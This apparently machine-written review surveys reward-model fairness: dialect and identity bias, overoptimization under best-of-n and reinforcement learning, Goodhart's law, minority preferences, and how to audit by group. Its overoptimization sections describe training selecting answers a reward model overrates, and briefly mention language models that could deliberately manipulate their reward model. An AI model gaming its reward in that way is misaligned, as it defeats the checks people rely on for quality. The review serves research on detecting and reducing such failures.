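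The translation may account for some of the drop in accuracy. Speakers of the dialect had judged the grammar rules accurate, but student raters gave texts produced with the pronunciation rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. A reward model might give awkward text a lower score in any dialect. Mire and colleagues also had the models score texts one at a time. On the machine-translated texts, all 17 models gave higher scores to the mainstream version. On 2,365 pairs written or translated by people, only six significantly favoured mainstream English, while nine favoured African American Language. Those texts were mostly tweets scored without a prompt, which is an unusual task for a reward model. The drop in accuracy is good evidence that the wording affects the ranking, but its size for naturally written text is uncertain.

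When a prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models also scored a reply in standard English higher than one in the same dialect. This may not be an error, because Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Researchers would have to ask the people who write such prompts to learn whether the models' scores are wrong.

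Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, changed the writer's stated identity but not the dialect. They trained a reward model on answers from a legal advice forum on Reddit, using upvotes as the label, then added "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of answers. When the answers were otherwise identical, the model scored the one with the woman's statement higher about 90 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell by 9 points when the better answer had the man's statement and the worse one had the woman's, and rose by 6 points when the statements were swapped.

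The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on four Reddit forums favoured answers from women, and usually favoured Black writers over white ones. Models trained on Anthropic's comparisons of machine-written answers gave the highest scores to answers that didn't state the writer's identity, and tended to favour white writers over Black ones. The underlying language models had different biases before this training but largely similar ones afterwards, so the bias probably comes mostly from the comparisons used in training. However, few people begin an answer by stating their gender, so the test shows that a reward model can respond to identity but not how often it would in practice.

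### Why average scores can mislead

A simpler test compares the average score each group receives. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) used academic fields as groups in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, partly because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had not published users' prompts together with demographic data. They took 2,000 papers from each of eight fields, including physics, economics and computer science. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for its abstract, and the answer was the paper's real abstract. They assumed that experts in every field write equally good abstracts, so a fair reward model should give every field the same average score.

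None of the eight reward models gave every field the same average score. In each model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields had significantly different averages. With 16,000 abstracts, even small differences are statistically significant, but some of these were not small. The reported statistics imply that an abstract's field accounted for 3 to 18 percent of the variation in scores, depending on the model.

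These differences do not show that any field is treated worse. A reward model's training objective depends only on the gaps between scores for answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to every answer to one prompt leaves it unchanged. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that scores for different prompts therefore have no guaranteed common scale. Physics and economics abstracts are never answers to the same prompt, so their scores may not be comparable.

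Average scores can hide errors or suggest ones that do not exist. The table uses invented scores for one pair of answers per group.

| Group | Score of the answer the group prefers | Score of the other answer | Average score | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Third | −8 | −10 | −9 | 100% |

The first two groups have equal averages, but the model always ranks the second group's answers in the wrong order. The third group's average is 10 points lower, although the model ranks its answers as accurately as the first group's. In the earlier 70/30 example, everyone asks the same question and sees the same answers, so the majority and the minority would have the same average score.

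Even if scores shared a scale, groups that ask different questions might rightly receive different average scores. For example, one group might mostly ask for recipes and another might ask whether they would win a lawsuit. People may find a good legal answer less helpful than a good recipe because it has to leave much unsettled. Forcing the averages to match would mean overrating the legal answers or underrating the recipes. Average scores for abstracts might also rightly differ between fields, because a title may reveal more about a paper's contents in one field than in another.

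*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) defines fairness by ranking instead. Its version of "demographic parity" requires the model to give the answer people preferred the same average probability in every group. If the groups are the two sets of raters in the 70/30 example, that probability is 70 percent for the majority and 30 percent for the minority, so the test detects the gap. Song and colleagues use the same term for equal average scores, and Aiken and colleagues used it in Togo for the share of a group selected minus the share that was poor. An auditor who reads that a model satisfies demographic parity therefore needs to check which quantity the researchers compared.

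The scale problem also affects some of the newer evidence on dialect. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) gave ten reward models reasoning problems in both standard and African American English, pairing both versions of each problem with the same correct answer. Eight models gave significantly different scores for the two dialects. On average, they scored answers to the standard English versions higher on algorithm tasks but lower on logic and planning tasks. All these effects were small. The results qualify the finding of Mire and colleagues that models consistently prefer mainstream English, but they don't contradict the drop in accuracy. Because Elle changed the prompt and kept the answer fixed, the difference may be a constant added to the score of every answer to a prompt, which would not change which answer scores highest.

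### People the answer is about

Demir and colleagues separated the harmless constant from the part that can affect training. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race (Black or white) or gender (male or female), and kept pairs where this should not change the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. For each prompt, a language model wrote 16 answers, and a reward model from Skywork scored them under both versions of the prompt. They compared only answers that did not mention race or gender, so the text was identical under both.

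The same answer scored about 0.24 points higher when the prompt described a white person instead of a Black one, or a man instead of a woman. A constant difference would not affect training methods that compare answers only within a prompt, but this difference depended on where the answer came from.

| Comparison | Answers written for the white or male version | Answers written for the Black or female version | Constant part | Bonus for matching the prompt |
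|---|---|---|---|---|
| White minus Black prompt | +0.33 | +0.15 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Male minus female prompt | +0.38 | +0.09 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The bonus is half the difference between the first two columns. It means the reward model gives higher scores to answers written for the person in the prompt, even though the person's race or gender should be irrelevant. Between two otherwise equal answers, a bonus of 0.15 gives the matching one about a 54 percent chance of being preferred. This preference is slight, but training can reinforce it over many prompts.

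Other tests measure whether reward models prefer stereotypes. In one question from a test called BBQ, two men, a Christian and a Muslim, flee the scene of an explosion, and the model chooses who probably planted the bomb. Sometimes the text adds that the Christian confessed, and sometimes it gives no evidence, so the right answer is "unknown". In the 2025 study, Elle found that the seven models' performance on BBQ varied greatly, but all of them did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups.

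A second test, StereoSet, has models choose among a stereotyped sentence, one that contradicts the stereotype, and an irrelevant one. UltraRM, which was among the most accurate models on BBQ, chose the stereotype most often for every demographic group. Three weaker models chose about equally among the three sentences, so their lack of preference for stereotypes may reflect a failure to distinguish relevant sentences from irrelevant ones rather than fairness.

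Reward models for images also have this problem. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that the race and gender of the people shown in pictures significantly predicted the scores, in patterns that matched real-world demographics better than they matched differences in image quality. The researchers compared edited versions of the same picture, but the edits often changed other details too, such as earrings, facial hair or the background, so race and gender may not account for all of the difference in scores.

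### Do better models have smaller gaps?

Song and colleagues conclude that better reward models also tend to be fairer, because the two with the highest RewardBench ranks had the smallest gaps between fields, at 12 and 10 percent. Each percentage is the gap divided by the model's average score. Reward scores have no natural zero, so adding a constant to all of them changes the percentage without changing any ranking. If a model's averages for different fields run from 1 to 3 around a mean of 2, the gap is 100 percent, but adding 8 points to every score reduces it to 20 percent. One model in the study had a gap of −112 percent because its average score was negative.

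Their other measure, the F-statistic, compares differences between fields with the variation within them. Adding a constant to every score does not change it. By that measure, the model ranked first on RewardBench had the second-largest group differences of the eight models. The table compares this result with three other studies. The correlations are calculated from the studies' published figures.

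| Study | General performance | Group gap | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, 8 models | RewardBench rank | F-statistic for academic fields | Better-ranked models had somewhat smaller gaps (rank correlation 0.45), which could be chance |
| Mire and colleagues, 17 models | Accuracy in mainstream English | Accuracy lost in African American Language | Almost none (correlation 0.16, with slightly larger losses for more accurate models) |
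| Kumar and colleagues, 7 models | Accuracy on legal advice | Average change in accuracy from statements about gender | Smallest gap in the least accurate model |
| Elle (2025), 7 models | Accuracy on BBQ | Preference for stereotypes on StereoSet | One of the most accurate models consistently preferred stereotypes |

Reward models with similar overall accuracy can differ in how much that accuracy changes from group to group. In the clearest example, five of Kumar and colleagues' models had almost the same accuracy, between 79.1 and 79.5 percent, but statements about gender changed it by an average of 5 points in one model and 14 in another. A developer who compared only the models' accuracy would not have seen this difference. Similarly, two models in the dialect study had accuracies of 82 and 83 percent in mainstream English, but one lost 7 points in African American Language and the other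 lost 2.

No study shows conclusively whether better models have smaller gaps. Each study tested at most 17 models, most of them several generations old, and the gaps measured and the kinds of groups compared differed between studies. The least accurate models can also distort the comparison, because a model that ranks answers almost at random has little accuracy to lose when the dialect or the writer changes.

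When raters disagree about a pair of answers, no single score can match every rater's ranking, which is what would guarantee equal accuracy across groups. Benchmarks tend to leave out such disagreements. Many RewardBench pairs, for example, compare an answer from a strong language model with one from a weaker model, and the benchmark counts the strong model's answer as correct. A reward model could get all of these pairs right and still score the majority's preferred answer higher whenever people disagree.

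## Experiments in optimization: whether a reward model's accuracy predicts what training on it produces

A reward model can give an answer a high score because the answer is good or because the model overrates it. Best-of-n sampling, which keeps only the highest-scoring of n answers, therefore selects overrated answers more often than a random choice would. This happens even though nobody is trying to game the score, whereas the families in Georgia had to ask for a second interview to change their scores.

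### Selection favours overrated answers

Suppose a developer uses best-of-n on two kinds of prompt, recipes and legal questions. For both kinds, the true quality of the candidate answers is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Every recipe score contains a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores 99 percent of the legal answers exactly right and overrates the other 1 percent by 10 points, whatever their quality.

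The average squared error is 1 for both kinds of prompt. Pairwise accuracy is 75 percent for recipes and 99 percent for legal questions. The table shows the average true quality of the answer that best-of-n picks.

| Candidates (n) | Perfect reward model | Recipes | Legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
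| 256 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 0.83 |

An overrated answer wins whenever one is among the candidates. This happens for 4 percent of legal questions with four candidates, 47 percent with 64, and 92 percent with 256. Legal questions therefore end up with worse answers than recipe requests, even though the reward model ranks legal answers far more accurately. If one group of users mostly asked for recipes and another mostly asked legal questions, an auditor who compared accuracy by group would wrongly expect the recipe group to get worse answers.

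With 1,000 candidates, the quality of the legal answers recovers to about 1.5, because about ten candidates are overrated by the same 10 points and the best of those ten wins. This recovery depends on the errors having a maximum size. If larger samples kept producing larger errors, the most overrated answer would win instead.

### Curves that rise and then fall

Researchers had often seen quality rise and then fall under optimization, but measuring this properly would have meant paying people to rate answers at every stage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model as the rater. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

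They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the optimized model's answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 when n is 64. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score closely followed these formulas:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

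The gold score rises faster at first when α is larger and starts to fall sooner when β is larger. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimize against them for longer. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence, which developers often use to limit overoptimization, had about the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

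They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, for example, the reward model might keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They also caution that the formulas may fail for language models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not do.

The experiment found weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss, a measure of how well they predict the labels, were equally robust to optimization. This gives some support to the usual held-out test. But the same gold model provided the labels for all these reward models and judged the results, so the labels matched the target by design and there was no label bias. The gold model also had only one set of preferences, so the experiment could not show whether different groups gained or lost.

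Later work has found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits results from methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Developers therefore can't avoid overoptimization just by leaving out the reward model.

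Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that each reward model could produce grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, doubling the maximum gain requires raising the number of relevant comparisons to roughly the fourth power, so a developer with 100 would need about 100 million. They have not yet tested this with human preferences or by training a language model.

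### When large errors are common enough to matter

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the damage depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. They model the score as true quality plus an error independent of that quality, and examine what happens when someone keeps only a smaller and smaller top share of the scores.

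| True quality | Error | Average quality as selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Bounded | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | Rises, then falls back to where it started |

In a normal distribution, each further step away from the average is much rarer than the last, so a very high score is more likely to come from a good answer with a fairly large error than from an ordinary answer with an enormous one. As with the test scores in the hiring model, a higher score means a better answer on average, though the difference in quality is smaller than the difference in scores. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of error alone could not have produced the declines they observed. Their reward models must have had heavier-tailed errors, or errors that depended on the answer.

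If errors follow a power law, doubling the size of an error makes it rarer only by a fixed factor, however large the error already is. An extremely high score then usually comes from one huge error and is almost no evidence of quality. If quality also follows a power law, the outcome depends on whether quality or error has the heavier tail. When error has the thinner tail, the score becomes a better guide to quality at the extremes.

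A high correlation between score and quality gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when quality is bounded and errors follow a power law, selecting less than about the top 14 percent of candidates could be harmful even at a correlation of 0.99. Best-of-64 sampling is well below that threshold, since it keeps only 1.6 percent of candidates. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

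The outcome can be worse if errors depend on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but extreme errors are most common for the worst answers. Selecting more strictly then lowers average quality without limit. An auditor who compared only the mean and variance of the errors would miss the problem.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also drop the assumption of independence. They find that if quality and error are jointly normal, quality keeps rising as long as it varies more than the error does, whether or not the two are correlated. In their heavy-tailed example, where low-quality answers tend to have larger errors, strict selection pushes quality towards its minimum.

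Normal errors can also limit the gain if they affect only some answers. Suppose the reward model scores every answer exactly, except those within one standard deviation of average quality, whose scores contain a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. As selection becomes stricter, overrated ordinary answers replace excellent ones, and the quality of the selected answers approaches one standard deviation above average. If the same error applied to all answers, quality would keep rising, because excellent answers would sometimes be overrated too. A developer could therefore make the reward model more accurate on the best answers and get worse results.

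Which of these cases best describes the reward models that developers use is unclear. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't know in advance where optimization will start to do harm, and should therefore limit it on principle. Gao and colleagues' predictions suggest that this point can sometimes be estimated, but they measured the decline with a gold model, which developers training on human preferences don't have.

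### Accuracy as a predictor

Several studies have tested whether more accurate reward models produce better language models. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons after randomly reversing a different share of the labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. They then optimized an 8-billion-parameter language model against each reward model and calculated how much of the possible gain in the gold score the language model achieved.

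Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, chose 13 reward models with a wide range of benchmark scores. They used each one to train four small language models and judged the results with another reward model. *R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models, language models that write out a judgement instead of only producing a score.

| Study | Method of optimization | Correlation between accuracy and result |
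|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 0.61 |
| Shang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| *R-Align* | Reinforcement learning | 0.37 |

Accuracy should probably predict results best in the first study, because its reward models differed mainly in how much random noise their labels contained. Even there, reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. The reward models in *R-Align* were all between 73 and 76 percent accurate on the benchmark, and such a narrow range tends to produce a low correlation. The second study deliberately used a wide range, so this can't explain its weak correlations.

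A reward model's accuracy predicts best-of-n performance better than it predicts the results of reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark with results for 113 reward models, reports that its scores strongly predict best-of-n performance. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the reward model and the language model came from the same model family. The link should be weaker for reinforcement learning because the training changes the answers being scored.

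Calibration was a much worse predictor than accuracy. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a standard measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.17 with best-of-n results and 0.06 with reinforcement learning results. Collecting more than two answers per prompt made the test somewhat more predictive.

Wen and colleagues' results for different kinds of prompt are the closest of these experiments to a test by group. Under best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated with results on mathematics at 0.61, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompt. Under reinforcement learning, the correlation for accuracy on mathematics prompts was 0.15, lower than the 0.31 for accuracy on safety prompts. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompt may influence each other during training.

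These categories group prompts rather than people, and the correlations are uncertain. But they give reason to doubt that a reward model's pairwise accuracy for a group will predict how well reinforcement learning serves that group. Training on everyone else's prompts also changes the answers the group receives.

### Why errors differ in their effects

Pairwise accuracy counts all ranking mistakes equally, but Shang and colleagues show that some barely affect training and others even help. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if it scores above the current average. If the reward model ranks two bad answers in the wrong order but scores both below average, training will usually make both less likely, so the mistake does little harm. Mistakes about answers that the language model almost never writes also have little effect. The same reward model can therefore be harmless for one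 language model and harmful for another.

An error in the reward can help training when a mediocre answer is common and the best answer is rare. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all others had −1. Training on the true rewards stalled on the mediocre answer for a long time. When the researchers replaced the mediocre answer's reward with an incorrect −1, training moved directly to the best answer.

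Shang and colleagues used this theory to design an accuracy measure that ignores mistakes unlikely to do harm. It usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4. *R-Align* found a much stronger predictor for generative reward models. On one benchmark, accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with training results, while a score based on both the verdict and the reasoning behind it had a correlation of 0.95. A reward model that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason, such as preferring the longer answer, may fail once training produces new answers.

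The size of the gaps between scores matters too. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reward variance, which is how much the scores vary among the answers a language model is likely to give to the same prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

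If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. A reward model could rank every pair of answers correctly but give the likely answers almost equal scores, so the language model would learn very slowly. A less accurate reward model with larger gaps between those scores could improve it faster. In the experiments, some reward models led to better results than training directly on the gold reward.

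This could affect people who disagree with the majority. In the earlier example of pooled raters, a 70/30 split produced a gap of 0.85 between the two scores, while a 52/48 split would produce one of only 0.08. Training may therefore improve answers slowly on questions where people are closely divided, even if each person has strong preferences. This is an inference from the theorem, since Razin and colleagues did not test groups of raters.

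Which reward model is best also depends on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared a judge trained specifically for the task with one without that training. Both reasoned before giving a verdict. The language model trained with the specialized judge reached a peak gold rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the one trained with the ordinary judge was at 542. A separate test in the paper found that the judge with the highest accuracy on fixed answers need not be the best one for training.

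Similarly, R² only weakly predicted how much a proxy means test reduced the poverty rate. In both cases, a general measure of prediction does not fully capture how the scores are used to make decisions.

### Minority preferences after training

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, trained a language model on the pooled preferences of two groups. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a reward model.) Using film reviews, they constructed a majority that preferred positive sentiment and a minority that preferred brevity. The trained model's text was very positive but did not reflect the minority's preference.

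A review can be both short and positive, so the model could have satisfied the minority while making reviews little or no worse for the majority. In the 70/30 example, no single answer could have satisfied everyone. The experiment is good evidence that training can drop a minority preference unnecessarily, but we can't infer from it how often this happens with real groups, whose preferences overlap more and vary from question to question.

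Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how far the trained model falls short of the best model for a given group. With other factors constant, the limit is proportional to

ε(1 − η) / β²

where ε reflects how different the group's preferences are, η is its share of the feedback, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original language model. (This β is unrelated to the one in the overoptimization formulas.) If two groups supply 80 and 20 percent of the feedback, the limit is four times as high for the smaller one. Halving the penalty, which allows more optimization, quadruples the limit for both.

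The paper calls this an impossibility result, but it is weaker than that name suggests. The shortfall is measured against a model made specially for the group, so a group could fall short and still be much better off than before training. The result also gives only a lower limit on the shortfall, which may be far below the actual value.

Their remedy is to train a separate reward model for each group, then train the language model to maximize the reward of whichever group has the lowest. They use the comparisons to group raters with similar preferences, so the method does not need demographic labels. Chakraborty and colleagues report that it served the groups better than a single reward model did in tests on a small language model and one with 7 billion parameters.

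However, the method has to compare rewards between groups, and reward scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 points to every score from one group's reward model would make that group look better off, so it might lose its priority. The developer has to choose a scale, and that choice partly determines which group counts as worst off.

Small groups also provide little data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) questions whether the method stays fair when the minority supplies few comparisons, and tests it with minorities of different sizes. It proposes learning features that the groups' preferences share, so that data from the majority can improve the minority's reward model. Earlier results from Gao and colleagues suggest why this may be necessary. Their reward models learned little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and a group that supplied 1 percent of 100,000 comparisons would have only 1,000.

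### Different groups may peak at different times

Gao and colleagues measured one average curve, but two groups could have different ones. The table uses invented values to apply their best-of-n formula to a majority of 80 percent and a minority of 20 percent. Both groups have an α of 1, but β is 0.2 for the majority and 0.6 for the minority, because we assume the reward model overrates more answers that the minority dislikes. Zero is the average quality without optimization.

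| Candidates (n) | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 1.15 | −0.12 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 1.22 | −0.60 | 0.86 |

A developer who looked only at the overall average would choose about 64 candidates, where the average peaks. With 64, the minority is slightly worse off than with no optimization, although it would have gained from using four. Going from 64 to 256 makes the minority much worse off but lowers the average by only 0.03, so the average barely reflects the harm.

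A shortage of data alone might not separate the groups this much. If the theory of Aouad and colleagues applied to each group separately, the maximum gain for a group with 10,000 relevant comparisons would be only about a tenth lower than for a group with 100,000. Its gain would peak after less optimization, at a KL divergence of about 9.2 instead of 11.5. A larger gap would have to come from something else, such as label bias or heavier-tailed errors on the answers one group receives.

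*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark based on individual preferences, reports that its scores predict the results of best-of-n and reinforcement learning much better than other benchmarks do. This suggests that testing a reward model before training on it can capture some differences between people. But predicting overall quality is easier than predicting which group will be worse off and when.

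Researchers do not appear to have measured overoptimization separately for real groups of people. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues each used a single gold model, and Wen and colleagues divided their results by type of prompt. Chakraborty and colleagues compared groups, but they constructed the groups' preferences and evaluated only the trained model, not how each group's outcome changed as optimization increased. It is therefore unknown whether outcomes for different real groups peak at different amounts of optimization, or whether a reward model's pairwise accuracy for a group before training would predict when that group's outcome starts to worsen.

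## Auditing a learned objective for errors that fall on one group

An audit of a learned proxy needs several checks, because no kind of error shows up in all of them. The order of the checks also matters, since an audit that starts with the scores leaves out people who don't have one.

| Step | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| List who is absent from the data | Coverage gaps | Errors about people who do have scores |
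| Compare the label with a better measure on a sample | Label bias | Any bias that both measures share |
| Report errors by group at the cut-off in use | Unequal exclusion | Groups that nobody listed, or that are too small to measure |
| Weight each error by its cost | Rare errors that do great harm | Harm that the chosen weights leave out |
| Repeat the test after optimization and over time | Errors that training selects for, and models that have aged | Harm done before the test |

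### Missing people and doubtful labels

For an aid programme, the first step is to compare the registry or phone records with a census or household survey, one group at a time. In Togo, this comparison would have shown that nearly a third of the surveyed households were outside the audit of phone scores. A developer can compare the raters who trained a reward model with the product's users by language, country and age.

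Groups can also drop out during the analysis. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) measured how often a language model's labels disagreed with those of individual human raters, and left out groups with fewer than 30 ratings. This is sensible because an error rate based on so few ratings is very imprecise, but auditors should name the groups they leave out.

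The same study is relevant to the second step, because developers now often use language models in place of raters. On one data set, the model's labels differed from 38 percent of Black raters' labels and from 23 to 30 percent of labels by raters from other ethnic groups. On two other data sets, its errors did not differ between groups. A developer would therefore have to run this check on each new task.

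A government can check its label by having some households keep diaries. Reward models have no equivalent benchmark, but a developer could give some of the same pairs to raters who have more time and can check facts. If these raters reverse the original labels more often on one group's questions, the original labels were worse for that group.

### Testing where the score decides

An audit should measure error rates at the cut-off the programme uses, because a different cut-off can disadvantage a different group. Best-of-64 has a very strict cut-off, so accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to its errors. A more direct test would have members of each group compare the selected answer with one drawn at random from the same 64. If the selected answer is better 80 percent of the time for one group and 55 percent for another, the second group gains much less from the selection.

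A test for bias in a language model can miss it if the comparison between groups is too obvious. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) asked language models to divide $10,000 among people who needed money. When the claimants plainly differed in race or gender, the median model always gave equal shares. When their circumstances also varied, which disguised the comparison, the median model split the money equally in only 2 percent of the race comparisons, and the gaps between groups were three to four times larger. An auditor who used only matched pairs would have found almost no bias.

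Weighting errors by the harm they do makes the audit more relevant but less precise. Suppose a tenth of poor households live at half the poverty line and the rest live at the line, and missing one of the poorest counts eight times as much as missing one of the others. A sample of 390 poor households gives about the same precision as 154 equally weighted ones, because the result depends heavily on the 39 poorest.

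After optimization, the auditor has to test the trained language model as well as the reward model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) evaluates rewards by training with them and comparing the results with those from random rewards and an answer key. A developer could do the same and have each group judge the results, which would supply the missing measurements of how real groups fare as optimization increases. For images, *Bias at the End of the Score* found that optimizing against reward models shifted the demographics of the people shown.

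Some developers no longer use a separate reward model that stays fixed. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the language model DeepSeek-V4 judges its own outputs during training, guided by written criteria. Its judgements may change as it learns, so an audit done before training could become out of date.

### How many people an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a 10-point gap in exclusion error, such as 45 percent in one group and 55 percent in another. The standard formula for the number of poor households needed from each group is

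n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two exclusion errors. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap. The answer is about 390 poor households per group. A 5-point gap would need about 1,570, because halving the gap quadruples the sample.

Finding those households is the harder part. If a group is 5 percent of the population and a fifth of it is poor, only one household in a hundred is both poor and in the group. Comparing two groups of this size requires 390 poor households from each, so a simple random survey would need about 39,000 households. Comparing one such group with everyone else requires a survey of about 20,500, because it will include plenty of poor households from the rest of the population.

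Few household surveys are that large. A survey of 6,000 households, about the size of the Togolese one, would include about 60 poor households from such a group and could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 points or more. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore not rule out serious harm. If the auditor can find the group's households in advance and sample them directly, the audit needs only about 1,950 interviews per group. Surveys that interview several neighbours in each village need more, because neighbours tend to be alike.

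Testing a reward model's accuracy takes a smaller sample because every comparison counts, not only those from poor people. Detecting a difference between 75 and 70 percent accuracy takes about 1,250 comparisons per group if the comparisons are independent, but those by the same person are not. If each rater judges 50 pairs and the correlation between one rater's results is 0.05, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, to about 4,300 comparisons from 86 raters per group. At that correlation, each group needs at least 63 raters, however many pairs each rater judges.

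The auditor also needs a larger sample to find out what happens when groups disagree. If they disagree on only a tenth of pairs, the auditor has to sample an average of ten random pairs to get one contested comparison.

### False alarms and unlisted groups

An auditor who tests 20 groups, each at the 5 percent level, has about a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. A common correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, detecting the 10-point gap then requires about 740 poor households per group instead of 390, so testing more groups makes a gap in any one of them harder to detect.

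An auditor can instead begin with a joint test across all groups. Elle checked one reward model's accuracy on questions about 48 groups this way and found larger differences than chance would explain. A joint test limits false alarms but doesn't identify which groups fare worse. The rates for individual groups can mislead, because an unusually high or low rate may come from a group with few questions. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* found that unequal numbers of raters can also create false gaps, so auditors should compare groups using the same number of ratings per item.

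An audit should report the size of an error separately from the evidence that it is real. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe two models whose predictions are both off by 0.05. One model's error is 20 times what sampling would normally produce, so it is clearly real. The other's is only twice what sampling would normally produce, so it could be due to chance.

Any list of groups leaves some out. An auditor who checks women and herders, for example, might miss widowed herders. Checking every possible group is not an option either. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that for almost any imperfect model, someone can construct a group it fails, for instance by collecting all the cases it gets wrong. The auditor therefore has to decide which groups matter, or at least what kinds of group to search for.

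### Multicalibration

Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, propose a way to search a very large collection of groups. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in the collection, and the groups can overlap, like women, rural people and rural women. For each group S and predicted probability v, the condition is roughly

|average of (y − v) among members of S with prediction v| ≤ α

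where y is 1 for a poor household and 0 for any other, and α is the error the auditor will tolerate. The collection contains every group that a specified class of computations can pick out, so nobody has to name the groups one by one. The original algorithm looks for a group whose predictions are wrong on average, corrects them, and repeats this until it finds no violation larger than α.

It guarantees that a probability means the same thing for every group in the collection. This does not make exclusion errors equal, as the example of town and herding households showed, or correct biased labels. An earlier version of the paper, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), distinguishes bias in the training data from bias that the analysis adds, and addresses only the second.

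Reward models usually receive the prompt and the answers but no information about the rater, so the algorithm cannot pick out a group of raters. In the earlier 70/30 example, the prediction of 70 percent is wrong for both groups, and no correction based on the text alone can fix it.

Multicalibration also needs a lot of data. Hansen and colleagues report that the original algorithm's theoretical data requirement typically grows with 1/α⁴, where α is the tolerated error, so halving α takes 16 times as many cases. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times. On tabular data, the algorithms did not improve the worst group's calibration for simple neural networks, which ordinary training had already calibrated well. The algorithms helped more with large image and language models.

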